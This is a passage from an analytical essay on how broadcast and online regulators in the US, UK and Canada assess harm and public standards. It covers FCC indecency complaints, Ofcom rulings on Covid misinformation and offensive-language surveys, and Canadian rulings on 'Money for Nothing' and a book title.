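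The FCC had some reason to expect more lenient treatment because, as it pointed out, the appeals court that settled the hours for indecency in 1995 had refused to demand scientific evidence that indecent broadcasts hurt children. The judges thought the state's interest in minors' well-being went beyond "clinically measurable injury". American courts have therefore required almost no proof that swearing on the radio in the afternoon does harm, but have rejected a large, if flawed, literature on violent games. This is partly because broadcasting has weaker constitutional protection and the indecency rule only delayed material until 10 p.m., though neither fact shows that swearing is more harmful than violent games.

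### Health claims on British television

British law lets Ofcom act on potential harm, without evidence that any viewer was actually harmed. On 8 April 2020, about two weeks into Britain's first coronavirus lockdown, the local channel London Live showed an 80-minute interview with David Icke, a former sports presenter known for conspiracy theories. Icke cast doubt on the motives behind official health advice. Twelve days later Ofcom ruled that the channel had broken Rule 2.1.

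Ofcom's concern was that viewers would distrust and ignore advice about the virus, leading to illness or death. It did not survey the audience or find anyone who had ignored the advice. It relied on the severity of the epidemic, the public's need for reliable information then, the lack of any support for Icke's claims and the fact that they went largely unchallenged. It accepted that broadcasters may air controversial views, including those that question health authorities. London Live's mistake was to let Icke speak for so long without anyone putting the contrary evidence to viewers.

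The GB News presenter Mark Steyn gave Ofcom a more precise claim to check. In April 2022 he told viewers that figures from the UK Health Security Agency, a government body, showed that a third dose of Covid vaccine was causing more infections, hospital admissions and deaths. He compared people who had taken the third dose with people who had not. The agency warned in its reports against judging the vaccine by these raw figures, because the two groups differed in age and health.

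A made-up example shows how badly such a comparison can mislead. Suppose the third dose halves everyone's risk of death, from 2 to 1 per cent among the old and from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent among the young. Each age group has 100,000 people, and 90,000 of the old but only 30,000 of the young take the dose.

| | Took the dose | Deaths | Did not | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 200 |
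| Young | 30,000 | 3 | 70,000 | 14 |
| Total | 120,000 | 903 (0.75%) | 80,000 | 214 (0.27%) |

People who took the dose die at nearly three times the rate of those who did not, even though the dose halved each person's risk. In March 2023 Ofcom found that Steyn's programme had materially misled viewers, who might make decisions about their health based on it. This ruling is much better supported than the one on Icke, because anyone could check Steyn's claim against the document he cited.

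In October 2022 Steyn interviewed the American writer Naomi Wolf, who described the vaccine programme as mass murder and compared it to what doctors did in pre-Nazi Germany. Ofcom ruled in May 2023 that GB News had again broken the code, this time Rule 2.1, because Wolf had put forward a serious conspiracy theory unchallenged. Ofcom found a breach in both programmes, although the April one had drawn a handful of complaints and the October one more than 400.

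Steyn asked the High Court to overturn the rulings, arguing in part that they violated his freedom of expression. Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed his case in July 2024. She was reviewing whether Ofcom had acted lawfully and proportionately, so she did not require it to prove that any viewer had refused a vaccine. In *Brown*, California had needed evidence much closer to that kind of proof.

Challenge within the programme mattered in all of these rulings because it breaks the causal path from broadcast to harm with little restriction on free speech. The guest can still speak, but viewers hear a reason to doubt him before they act on what he said. However, Ofcom did not test whether a presenter's sceptical question changes what viewers believe, and some viewers may well trust the guest more because he annoyed the presenter.

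A more serious worry is that Ofcom measures potential harm largely against official advice, which is sometimes wrong. In spring 2020 British officials discouraged the general public from wearing masks, but later made them compulsory in shops. The AstraZeneca vaccine turned out to cause rare blood clots, and in 2021 the government's advisers recommended alternatives for younger adults. A broadcaster who had argued for masks or warned about clots early would have been right. Ofcom's rules allow broadcasters to challenge official advice if they supply evidence or a contrary view, but a nervous broadcaster may find it easier to drop the subject.

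### Harm by category

Ofcom can watch an 80-minute interview, but it can't watch everything on social media. For online services Parliament therefore did much of the work of finding harm in advance. In the Online Safety Act 2023, as Ofcom explains, harm means physical or psychological harm, which can build up over time or reach a child indirectly. The Act lists twelve kinds of content harmful to children in two groups:

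- **Primary priority content** is pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services that allow it must use effective age checks to keep all children away from it.
- **Priority content** covers eight kinds, including bullying, abuse and hatred aimed at particular groups, graphic violence, dangerous stunts and encouragement to take harmful substances. Services must protect children in the age groups they judge to be at risk from it.

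A service only has to decide whether a post belongs to a listed kind, not show that the post has hurt or will hurt anyone. Ofcom publishes guidance with examples of what does and doesn't belong. A third class, non-designated content, covers anything else that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children" in the United Kingdom. For this class, the service itself has to work out what the harm is, how likely it is and which group is at risk.

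The original bill would also have covered adults. Under the version that ministers introduced in March 2022, the largest platforms would have had to assess the risks of certain legal but harmful material and state in their terms how they would treat it. They could have chosen to leave it up, but critics expected them to delete it to avoid trouble with Ofcom. Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate for the Conservative leadership, called the bill legislation for "hurt feelings". That November the government dropped these duties, saying they would have created a category of speech between legal and illegal. Instead, it required platforms to enforce their own terms and give adults tools to filter what they see. The Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, objected that suicide and self-harm material does not stop being dangerous when someone turns eighteen. They were right, and the different treatment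 of adults rests on their freedom to choose what they read, not on a difference in the evidence of harm.

### Ofcom's 2026 report on children

Section 63 of the Act requires Ofcom, at least every three years, to review how common content harmful to children is and how severe the harm is, and to advise whether Parliament's two lists of such content need changing. In February, Ofcom published its *Call for evidence* (2026), which gave organisations a month to send material on all these points. For its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, Ofcom also drew on its April 2025 register of risks, which collects evidence on each kind of content.

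Ofcom found that the share of children who encounter harmful content had not changed significantly in the first nine months after the child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects had become more or less severe, though children still said that such content damaged their well-being. Personalised feeds were a common route to several kinds of harmful content, but Ofcom did not establish that they were the reason exposure had stayed level.

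Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report*, published in May 2026, compares children's experiences before and after the duties began. It uses a tracking survey with two waves, the first in March and April 2025. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, gives the sample as 6,529 children. If that figure covers two waves of equal size, the margin of error on a change between them could be as much as 2.4 percentage points either way, even for a perfectly random sample. A real fall of two points, which would be well over 100,000 children across the country, could easily go unnoticed.

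The press headline *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) goes further than Ofcom's findings. The Act's duties applied to every child in the country from the same date, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Exposure might have risen without the Act, which would make a level figure a success. It is equally possible that the Act did nothing. The distinction matters in practice because Baroness Keeley, who chairs a House of Lords inquiry into the Act, cited the finding when she asked witnesses whether the law could still achieve its aims (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

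Another weakness is that the headline measure counts children who saw harmful content, however often they saw it. A girl who used to see fifty posts a day about hating her body and now sees one still counts as exposed. This matters especially for the report's most concrete recommendation, that Parliament add body stigma content and depression content to the priority list. In 2025 Ofcom had treated both as non-designated content, largely because of what they do to children who see them in high volumes, and the headline measure can't detect a change in volume.

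The recommendation to regulate body stigma and depression content more strictly came sooner than one might have expected. Sadie Welch of the law firm Pinsent Masons had noted that Ofcom itself thought it might be too early to recommend significant changes, because evidence takes a long time to build up. If Parliament agrees, services will have to control children's access to both kinds of content more closely, according to Pinsent Masons' *Body stigma and depression content earmarked for stricter UK regulation*.

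They will then face the FCC's old problem of definition. The experts who met Ofcom in September 2024 found body image content hard to define and thought it probably included some fitness content (Ofcom, *Note from expert roundtable on 'Body image content'*). Ofcom's definition of depression content includes material that glamorises, glorifies or romanticises depression, hopelessness or despair. Baker (2026), of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, mocked this definition with a picture of *The Death of Chatterton*, a Victorian painting of a beautiful young poet lying dead in his garret. He was wrong to call the proposal a new offence, since it concerns what platforms must do for children, but the painting does seem to meet the definition, as would many songs that unhappy teenagers find comforting.

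### Which mistake to risk

A regulator with incomplete evidence can restrict something harmless or permit something harmful. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that some material is harmful. Let *H* be the damage from permitting harmful material and *C* the damage from restricting harmless material. Permitting the material has an expected loss of *pH*, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, if the restriction works. The regulator should therefore restrict the material when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If wrongly permitting the material is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the regulator should restrict it when the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should do so only when harm is more likely than not.

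The formula is simple, but people with different values will put very different numbers into it. It explains why the same evidence can justify one measure and not another. Having to show a programme after 10 p.m. or add a sceptical question to an interview is a minor restriction, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. A complete ban needs much stronger evidence. London Live could have interviewed Icke within the rules, which makes Ofcom's weak evidence in that case easier to accept. The same evidence would not have justified keeping him off television.

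The two mistakes also hurt different people. When a regulator permits something harmful, the victims are mostly children or people who are already ill, and they may never know what hurt them. When it restricts something harmless, it hurts speakers and people who would have benefited, such as a depressed sixteen-year-old who can no longer find others describing the same feelings. Platforms have a reason to prefer the second mistake, because Ofcom can fine them for failing to protect children but can rarely fine them for removing too much. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that Ofcom is concerned about this "over moderation" and intends to raise it with the companies.

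When a product spreads faster than research on it, waiting for proof can leave children exposed to harm in the meantime. Long-term studies of television took fifteen years, and eight in ten British children already use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). A regulator that acts early could still check later whether it was right. If Parliament had applied the child-safety duties to some services six months before others, Ofcom could have compared how often children met harmful content on the two groups of services. The objections are that a staggered start would have left some children unprotected for longer, and that children who use several services would have blurred the comparison. But because the duties had a single start date, Ofcom still can't tell whether they protected anyone.

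## Finding out what the public accepts

Ofcom must apply "generally accepted standards", and the FCC must apply the standards of the average viewer or listener. Both standards depend on what the public thinks, so each regulator needs a way to find out. It can pay researchers to ask the public, rely on its own judgement, or count complaints. Ofcom has mostly combined research with judgement. The FCC has relied on judgement and used complaints to decide which programmes to judge.

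### Six hours in a workshop

In autumn 2019 the polling company Ipsos MORI ran six day-long workshops for Ofcom, where members of the public from around the UK discussed clips, imaginary programmes and the rules in the broadcasting code. The researchers also held nine small discussion groups and 24 interviews with people from ethnic minorities, gay, lesbian and bisexual people, transgender people, disabled people and 16- to 21-year-olds. According to Ofcom's *Audience expectations in a digital world* (2020), participants wanted to keep all the rules, though few had known much about them beforehand. They put protecting children first. They thought harm was more serious than offence, and discrimination against particular groups was worse than swearing or nudity.

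Participants formed some of these opinions during the day. Many began by saying that adults should decide for themselves what to watch, but after seeing the clips they increasingly thought that some adults, and society generally, could be harmed. Participants often ranked incitement to crime or hatred among the most important issues after considering what might happen without rules, though they had not been worried about it when they arrived.

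It is hard to say whether the public's standard is the opinion people hold before a workshop or the one they hold after it. The later opinion is better informed, and a regulator making rules for years ahead has reason to prefer it. But viewers at home watch without six hours of discussion, and "offence" refers to their reactions. A regulator that uses workshops should probably record and publish participants' opinions from both before and after the discussion.

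Some participants thought concern about offence had gone too far and worried about its effect on comedy. But some in the gay, lesbian and bisexual groups thought homophobia was still common on air and that people took it less seriously than racism. Workshops are good at bringing out views like these, but they involve too few people to show how many others share them.

### Rating 186 words

For Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021), Ipsos MORI asked 368 people to rate 186 words over five days. They scored each word they knew from one (totally unacceptable) to ten (totally acceptable), once for use before the 9 p.m. watershed and once for use after it. Ipsos MORI also ran 25 interviews and 37 online focus groups of five or six people. Twenty-one of the groups were for particular minorities, including Black African, Bangladeshi, Chinese and Jewish participants.

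The survey was the weaker half of the study. About 800 people signed up, matching the country's mix of age, gender, region and working status, but more than half dropped out, and the researchers could not set quotas for those who finished. People who find slurs distressing may have been more likely to stop, which would make the public look more tolerant than it is. Respondents also had to judge each word without context, and some objected that they could not do this. Ofcom's rule on offence depends on context, so a score for a word on its own is only a starting point for applying the rule.

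The focus groups discussed real broadcasts. Many participants were readier to accept *Carry On Cleo*, a 1964 comedy film with a white actor in dark make-up, than an old episode of the game show *Strike It Lucky* in which the host mimicked the accent of a contestant from Hong Kong. They saw some cultural value in the film. The game show had plenty of other episodes to repeat, and its host was making fun of a real woman, who looked uncomfortable to many of them. Participants were also fairly forgiving of a radio presenter who swore by accident. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed* (2021), which publicised the study, begins with the finding that people are more tolerant of accidental swearing if an apology follows quickly.

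The newest wave has a much better survey. In March 2026 Ipsos questioned 4,289 adults, using quotas to make the sample resemble the country, and at least 1,000 of them rated each of 183 terms. If the samples behave like random ones, the margin of error on a percentage is about three points either way with 1,000 respondents, against about five with 368. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), published in October, also gives each term separate ratings for before and after the watershed for the first time. But this wave had only 24 focus groups and ten interviews.

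Ofcom reports that the results were broadly consistent with those of 2021. Participants thought society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discriminatory language. They accepted more on streaming services, where viewers choose what to watch, and some questioned whether the watershed still mattered.

Public tolerance of strong language can fall as well as rise, so a regulator cannot safely assume that people are getting used to it. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) repeated its own survey in late 2025. *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* (2026) reports that tolerance had fallen since 2021, partly reversing a long rise.

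### Where groups disagreed

Ofcom's 2021 study put each word into one of three categories. Mild words need little context, moderate ones need more, and strong ones need a clear justification. Several categories conceal disagreements between groups:

| Word | Overall category | How groups differed |
|---|---|---|
| The f-word | Strong | Older participants tended to say strong and middle-aged ones moderate; younger groups ranged from mild to strong |
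| "Coconut", for a Black or Asian person thought to act white | Moderate | South Asian groups mostly thought it mild or inoffensive; Black groups generally found it offensive |
| "Tinker" | Moderate | Offensive to Travellers; many others did not know it had anything to do with them |
| "Fenian", a sectarian term for a Catholic | Moderate | Fewer than 40 per cent of survey respondents knew it; Scottish and Northern Irish participants who knew such terms often thought them strong |
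| "Handicapped" | Mild | Some people thought it the polite term; those who knew more about the language of disability said moderate or strong |

Age mattered most for swearing and for old programmes, which older participants were more inclined to judge by the standards of the time when they were made. Women rated words for body parts as less acceptable than men did. Views on words aimed at a minority often depended on whether someone knew the word's history or had been called it themselves. A majority may find "tinker" harmless because they don't know what the word means, rather than because they have considered the matter and decided against Travellers.

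Survey respondents rated "God" the most acceptable of all the words for use before the watershed, with "Jesus Christ" close behind. Some non-religious participants said they couldn't judge on behalf of Christians, though one young Welsh Christian said the words were no longer bothersome. Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants accepted *kaafir*, an Arabic word for an unbeliever, as a description of a non-Muslim but thought it could be highly offensive when someone used it to question a Muslim's faith.

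A regulator can't safely guess which words a group will find offensive. Chinese participants generally did not object to "Oriental", as an outsider might have expected, though they preferred something more specific. A large national survey would not have helped much either, because about one person in 200 in Britain is Jewish, so in a representative sample of 1,000 only about five Jewish people would rate any one word. The separate focus groups were the only practical way to hear from them, but two groups of five or six are not much better for estimating percentages. Reliable estimates would require a survey that deliberately recruits several hundred people from each small group, which is expensive.

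### How Ofcom used the answers

The researchers based their three categories on the survey scores, then moved some words after listening to the focus groups. These changes were a matter of judgement, and anyone who wants to check them needs to see the original scores. Ofcom then published the categories in a quick reference guide for broadcasters, so a producer can look up a word before a programme goes out. The FCC's 2001 guidance explained its test with examples from past rulings, but it did not rate words or draw on research into public opinion.

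Ofcom considers the research but isn't bound by it. In its *Research update* (2021), the regulator said it did not expect the new findings to change its approach fundamentally. Ofcom's *Offensive Language Breaches* (2022) reports that when the regulator ruled on seven cases of offensive language the following May, it took account of the previous study, from 2016, because that study applied when the programmes aired. This is fair to broadcasters, who can't follow a survey that doesn't exist yet, but it means that a ruling may reflect attitudes from five or more years earlier.

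A case from this year shows how research can help a regulator judge material its own staff might not understand. At 1.26 p.m. on a Saturday in April, the Asian music station Sabras Radio played a song that used the word "motherfucker" 18 times, in Punjabi and English. The station said the presenter had thought it was a clean version. RadioToday's *Sabras Radio found in breach over offensive lyrics* (2026) reports that Ofcom checked the translation and found a breach of its rules on offence and on language when children are likely to be listening. In 2021, participants in the Indian focus groups had said that the Punjabi word was fairly common in rap songs and therefore more acceptable to them, but they still did not want it on the radio when children were likely to be listening. Ofcom's ruling fits the opinion of the people most likely to be in the station's audience.

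### The FCC's average viewer

The FCC has never had comparable research for its indecency rulings. It inferred the average viewer's opinions from its "collective experience" of the people it dealt with, hardly any of whom were typical. Politicians hear from angry constituents, broadcasters want looser rules, and many interest groups exist because they want stricter ones. Even the ordinary citizens who write to a federal agency about a television programme are unusual, because most viewers never do.

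The best defence of the FCC comes from obscenity trials. American jurors also apply community standards, and the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that they may rely on their own knowledge of what people around them accept, without expert evidence. If jurors can do that, perhaps the FCC's five commissioners can too. But a court draws jurors from the community whose standards they apply, and in a federal trial all twelve must agree to convict. The president chooses the commissioners, who mostly come from law and politics and can decide by a vote of three to two.

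Stations also find it very hard to challenge a regulator's inference from experience. When the FCC decided that soldiers could swear in a war film but blues musicians could not in a documentary, it did not say what it had heard from the public that distinguished the two. A survey could have been wrong too, but a station could have criticised its sample or questions, or paid for a better survey.

The Super Bowl halftime show of February 2004, in which Justin Timberlake briefly exposed Janet Jackson's breast, was a rare case where a poll existed. The FCC received more than half a million complaints and eventually fined CBS. An Associated Press poll that month found that about four in five Americans thought a federal investigation was a waste of money. That doesn't show that they approved of the display, because someone can find it tasteless and still think the government shouldn't spend money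 investigating it. It would have helped the FCC to know whether people thought the broadcast was acceptable at that hour and on that kind of programme, but the commission didn't arrange a poll on that question.

Surveys shouldn't decide cases, because the freedom to speak shouldn't depend on what most people like. But the FCC had already made the average viewer part of its test, so it was better to measure that viewer's opinions than to guess them.

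### From 111 complaints to 1.4 million

The FCC does not monitor programmes for indecency. It waits for complaints, so they affect what it punishes even if the number of them has no influence on the ruling. According to the FCC's own annual totals, they rose like this:

| Year | Indecency complaints | Programmes they concerned | Complaints per programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 111 | 111 | 1 |
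| 2001 | 346 | 152 | 2 |
| 2002 | 13,922 | 389 | 36 |
| 2003 | 166,683 | 375 | 444 |
| 2004 | 1,405,419 | 314 | 4,476 |

Between 2002 and 2004, indecency complaints in the United States rose a hundredfold, while the number of programmes they concerned fell by about a fifth. Because far more people were complaining about the same few programmes, the rise in complaints alone does not show that television had become vastly more indecent or Americans vastly less tolerant.

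The Parents Television Council, a campaign group that the conservative activist Brent Bozell founded in 1995, employed staff to record prime-time television and note the sex, violence and swearing. It then emailed its supporters about particular episodes, with a form that let them complain to the FCC in a few clicks, so people could object to a programme they hadn't watched. In December 2004 the trade magazine *Mediaweek* reported an FCC estimate that the council had generated 99.8 per cent of the indecency complaints in 2003. For most of 2004 the share was 99.9 per cent, excluding complaints about the Super Bowl.

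If the 2003 estimate is right, everyone else in the United States sent the FCC a few hundred complaints that year, about as many as it received from the whole country in 2001. The increase before the Super Bowl would then have come almost entirely from the council getting better at generating complaints. The council claimed to have generated about 65,000 of the complaints about the Super Bowl itself, or roughly an eighth, so most of those came from people it had not prompted.

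People associated with the council also sent nearly all of the complaints about Bono's swearing at the Golden Globes. Ruane puts the total at over 230. The commissioners overruled their staff after protests from campaigners and members of Congress, so a ruling that affected every station in the country began with complaints from a small part of the public.

Some of the rise came from a change in how the FCC counted complaints, as Adam Thierer, a critic of the agency's policy at a free-market think tank, found in 2005. The FCC had once treated a batch of identical emails as a single complaint. From mid-2003 it counted each email, and it later counted the same email more than once if the sender had copied it to several offices. The blogger Jeff Jarvis also found duplicates when he asked to see the 159 complaints behind a fine of nearly $1.2 million for a Fox reality show, *Married by America*.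 The FCC could produce only 90, which came from 23 people. All but two of those people had sent virtually the same letter, so by his count only three people had composed a complaint.

The mistake was to treat the number of complaints as a measure of what the country thought. The complaints could still be sincere. A mother who signs a form letter may be just as upset as one who writes her own, and people with little influence usually get a hearing by organising. The complainants were also real, unlike many of the people whose names appeared on comments to the FCC about internet rules in 2017.

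### Why the smaller group can look bigger

Suppose a million viewers think a television drama about assisted dying glamorises the practice. They belong to no organisation, and 100 of them complain. A campaign group with 20,000 members thinks the drama demonises assisted dying. It sends all its members a link to a complaint form, and 1,000 of them use it.

| | People who objected | Share who complained | Complaints |
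|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it glamorised assisted dying | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Thought it demonised assisted dying | 20,000 | 1 in 20 | 1,000 |

The campaign accounts for 2 per cent of the people who objected but 91 per cent of the complaints. A regulator that counted complaints would conclude that the drama was too hard on assisted dying, although about fifty times as many people thought the opposite. If researchers drew 1,000 people at random from everyone who objected, about 980 would come from the larger group and 20 from the campaign.

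The campaign's members are 500 times as likely to complain, so they can produce as many complaints as a group up to 500 times their size. The regulator can't correct for this, because it knows how many people complained but not how likely each group was to complain. It could guess, but its estimate of what the public accepts would then depend almost entirely on the guess. A company has the same problem when it counts how many users press thumbs-down on a chatbot's answers about abortion.

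The people who complain least may have the most to complain about. In Ofcom's workshop study, some Pakistani, Indian and Bangladeshi participants had never heard of the regulator and did not think any rules applied to channels aimed at their communities. If they are typical, a low number of complaints about those channels is weak evidence that viewers are content.

### Two British controversies

Ofcom has been less swayed by the number of complaints. It cleared Diversity's dance routine on *Britain's Got Talent* without an investigation, despite some 24,500 complaints. Newspapers had reported only about a thousand in the first few days, and the total grew as the controversy did, so many of the later complainants may have read about the routine before they saw it. The following summer the public voted it the year's must-see moment at the BAFTA television awards. That vote was no more representative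 than the complaints, since the group's fans had good reason to take part. Together they show how easily counting different volunteers can give opposite answers about the same routine.

The other case was more difficult. In March 2021 Oprah Winfrey interviewed the Duchess of Sussex, who said that she had felt suicidal as a member of the royal family and that the palace had refused to help. On ITV's breakfast programme *Good Morning Britain* on 8 March, the presenter Piers Morgan said he didn't believe a word of it. More than 50,000 people complained to Ofcom, a record, and so did the duchess. Morgan left the programme the next day. A petition to bring him back soon had more signatures than Ofcom had received complaints.

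Ofcom investigated and announced in September that ITV had not broken the code, though it called the decision finely balanced. It accepted that Morgan's remarks could have harmed and offended viewers, and criticised his apparent disregard for the seriousness of suicidal thoughts. But the interview was of real public interest, and Ofcom thought forbidding him to doubt it would be a "chilling" restriction on free expression. It also gave weight to how others on the programme, including his co-presenter Susanna Reid and ITV's royal editor, had challenged him. It told ITV to take more care with discussions of suicide and to consider giving warnings and details of where to get help.

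Ofcom's research gives some support to the emphasis on challenge, because participants in the 2020 study considered whether a programme included a range of views when they judged controversial clips. But challenge addresses the complaint about offence better than the one about harm. A viewer who was hiding suicidal thoughts had just heard a famous presenter dismiss someone who admitted having them, and an argument in the studio may not have reassured that viewer. Ofcom had no study of whether it would, and could not tell from the 50,000 complaints.

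The song on Sabras Radio led to a finding of breach after what RadioToday reported as just "a complaint", while the two major controversies led to no such finding. This seems right, because complaints are an easy way to find broadcasts that nobody at the regulator would otherwise have heard, and they can contain arguments that staff had not considered. One complaint is enough for either purpose. A regulator could learn more from complaints by grouping identical ones, asking whether each complainant had seen the whole programme, and publishing the number of distinct arguments alongside the total. To find out how many people share a complaint, it has to survey a sample of people who did not volunteer their views. Ofcom said in its 2020 study that complaint figures were "only part of the picture".

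### Reporting a divided answer

Even a good survey can mislead if the regulator publishes only an average. Suppose 1,000 people rate two words on Ofcom's ten-point scale. Half of them give the first word a five and half give it a six, while half give the second word a one and half give it a ten. Both words have a mean of 5.5, so a broadcaster who saw only the mean would treat them alike, even though the first is mildly awkward for everyone and the second is fine to half the people and intolerable to the rest.

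The 2021 study lists *murtad* as moderately offensive. The word is Arabic for someone who has left Islam, which in some countries is punishable by death. Ofcom reports that South Asian participants who knew the word either found it strongly offensive or did not find it offensive at all, which suggests that hardly any of them held the moderate view that the guide presents as the public's.

*Kaala* and its feminine form *kaali*, which mean "black" in Hindi and Urdu and can be slang for a Black person, are also in the moderate category. Pakistani groups mostly thought them mild, Indian groups moderate and Bangladeshi groups strong, so the overall rating fits only the Indian groups. Each community had three groups of five or six people, so a larger study might not find the same differences. That is another reason to publish each community's rating with the number of people asked, instead of merging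 the ratings into one word.

A regulator can fix this by publishing the distribution, meaning the share of people who gave each score. A bar chart would show one hump in the middle for the first imaginary word and a spike at each end for the second. If a regulator has room for only two figures, the share who gave a one or two and the share who gave a nine or ten would be more useful than the mean.

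A national distribution can still hide the views of a small group. If a word appals every Traveller in the country and nobody else, the people who object will be well under 1 per cent of a representative sample, so their bar on a chart will be almost invisible. The regulator should therefore also publish results for the people a word refers to, including how many of them it asked, and report how many respondents did not know the word. A radio station with a mainly Bangladeshi audience could then look up what Bangladeshi listeners think of *kaala*, and would have a good reason not to rely on the rating "moderate".

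## Deciding whose harm counts when groups disagree

A survey can show that one group finds a word harmless and another finds it hateful, but regulators must still decide whether a station may broadcast it. Canada is especially useful for studying that decision because its rules protect named groups as well as a general audience. In two Canadian cases, one about a rock song and one about a book title, regulators had to choose whose reaction mattered.

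### Rules that name groups

Section 3(b) of Canada's Radio Regulations forbids stations from broadcasting abusive comment that, in context, tends or is likely to expose people to hatred or contempt because of their race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, sexual orientation, age or disability. Television has a matching rule. The test is how the comment may affect other people's view of the group, so a sketch that upsets every Sikh in Canada doesn't break the rule unless it is also likely to make others despise Sikhs. A rant can break the rule even if no Sikh hears it. The CRTC relied partly on this rule in 2004, when it refused to renew the licence of CHOI-FM, a Quebec City station.

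Private broadcasters also have their own, wider code, the Canadian Association of Broadcasters' *Equitable Portrayal Code*, which covers the same groups and adds marital status. It prohibits "unduly negative portrayals" of them, such as stereotypes, degrading material or ridicule of their traditions. Another clause requires stations to avoid derogatory language about these groups and to keep up with changes in what the community accepts.

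Clause 10 of the code lists three contexts that can excuse material otherwise in breach of the code. A programme may include bigoted people, real or fictional, if it isn't itself abusive. Comedy may use stereotypes if the result is light and relatively inoffensive, though a comic intention is not a complete defence. Journalism, scholarship and other serious treatment may include offensive material if it doesn't incite contempt or hatred.

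The CRTC (2008) approved the code after considering comments from six parties. Some thought the word "unduly" made it too weak. The commission replied that not every stereotype does harm, and that only harmful portrayals, not those that merely offend or raise questions of taste, could justify a regulator's intervention. Evanov, a radio company, worried instead that stations might leave these groups out of programmes altogether to avoid complaints. The CRTC answered that it had separate requirements on diversity in broadcasting. This didn't fully answer Evanov's concern, since a producer who fears complaints can still write a disabled character out of a script.

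Evanov also wanted an open-ended list of groups. The CRTC kept the closed list because it matched the groups that Canada's Charter protects. It said these categories are based on immutable characteristics, although marital status, which is one of them, can change.

### How the Council handles a complaint

Most private stations answer first to the Canadian Broadcast Standards Council (CBSC), which they fund. Suppose a woman in Calgary hears a host on a private station say something that she thinks insults Muslims. Under the procedure the CBSC describes, she has 28 days to complain in writing, because stations don't have to keep recordings for longer than that. She must have heard the broadcast herself and give her name, though the Council won't publish it. The Council sends her complaint to the station's managers, who have to reply to her. This exchange often satisfies people. If it doesn't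 satisfy her, she can return a form asking for a ruling.

Council staff can reject her complaint by letter if earlier rulings have cleared similar material. Otherwise the complaint goes to a panel, usually made up of the chair, three members of the public and three people from the industry. They play the recording and read the correspondence, but they hold no hearing and call no witnesses. The Council aims to publish its decision within four months of her request. If the panel finds a breach, the station must announce the finding on air twice, once at a peak time and once in the time slot when the host made the remark. The Council can't fine the station or take away its licence. If she loses, she can ask the CRTC to consider the complaint afresh.

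The Council will investigate in response to a single complaint and gives a petition no more weight than one letter, so an email campaign like those aimed at the FCC would gain nothing. However, its published decisions give a skewed picture of its work, because it does not release the letters in which staff turn complainants down.

Separate panels handle English and French programmes, which lets them treat the same word differently. In 2017 the Council decided that stations could use "fuck" in French, where it is less vulgar, but should avoid it in English, according to a commissioner's opinion in CRTC (2022).

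### One complaint about "Money for Nothing"

On 1 February 2010, CHOZ-FM in Newfoundland played "Money for Nothing", a 1985 hit by the British band Dire Straits. The original version contains the word "faggot" three times, and one listener complained that it discriminated against gay people. The station replied that the song had been played on the radio countless times, was very popular and had won awards. The listener pointed out that the station cut offensive language from other songs.

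The Council's Atlantic panel ruled against the station in January 2011 for airing a song that contained a derogatory word for gay people. According to CBSC's *Use of derogatory word for gays in a song breaches broadcast codes* (2011), the panel thought the word had become unacceptable, even if people had once tolerated it. The station could have aired an edited version of the song without breaching the codes.

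The complaint concerned one station, but the Council's chairman told The Washington Times (2011) that the ruling set a nationwide precedent for private broadcasters. People argued furiously about the ruling on Twitter, and some applauded it, according to Global News' *Dire Straits hit deemed unacceptable for Canadian airplay*. Stations in Halifax and Edmonton played the unedited song in protest, as Moose Radio's *Dire Straits’ ‘Money for Nothing’ Banned in Canada* reported. About 250 people wrote to the CRTC, mostly to object to the ruling, and many of them thought the CRTC had made it.

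Nine days after the decision, the CRTC asked the Council to reconsider. Its letter, *Correspondence involving the song “Money for Nothing” by Dire Straits* (2011), called for a panel drawn from the whole country and for public comments through the Council's website. It also listed factors for the panel to weigh, including the song's message and age, the prominence of the word, and how long stations had been playing the song.

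The new panel published its decision in August. It learned from the public's comments that the songwriter, Mark Knopfler, had taken the words almost verbatim from a worker in a New York appliance shop grumbling enviously about a musician on MTV. CBSC's *The Canadian Broadcast Standards Council varies in part the decision* (2011) reports that most of the panel thought the song told this man's story and satirised him, so either the artistic or the comic exception was enough to justify the word. But the whole panel agreed that the word was still unacceptable in general. Hardly anyone who emailed had defended it, and one gay listener had heard it from people throwing glass bottles and again during a beating.

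The Council had good reasons to change its decision, although the CRTC cited "the strong public reaction" when it asked for the review. The letters contained facts that the first panel didn't have, and the exception for bigoted characters fits the song very well. The first panel's mistake probably came from the procedure. A panel that calls no witnesses depends on the station to explain the context, and this station's best argument was that the song had won awards.

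One member of the new panel dissented because listeners had not heard any of this background either. The dissenter argued that context should be judged "through the ears and eyes of the public", and that people under thirty would probably not know the story. This is a serious objection, although the lyrics reveal some of the story because the narrator keeps complaining about moving fridges.

The panel's research also showed that the word was dispensable. The band had released versions without it since 1985, and 17 of the 23 concert recordings the panel found on YouTube omitted it. The Council therefore left stations free to play the original but encouraged them to choose the version that suited their audience.

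### A book title on Radio-Canada

Complaints about Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster's French-language service, go to its ombudsman instead of the Council. On 17 August 2020 its Montreal programme *Le 15-18* discussed a petition against a film professor at Concordia University. She had told her class the title of *Nègres blancs d'Amérique* (1968), in which Pierre Vallières, a leading thinker of Quebec's militant separatist movement, compares the position of French-speaking Quebecers to that of African-Americans. In six and a half minutes the host and a commentator said the offending word four times, three times in French and once in English (the N-word, which is in the book's translated title).

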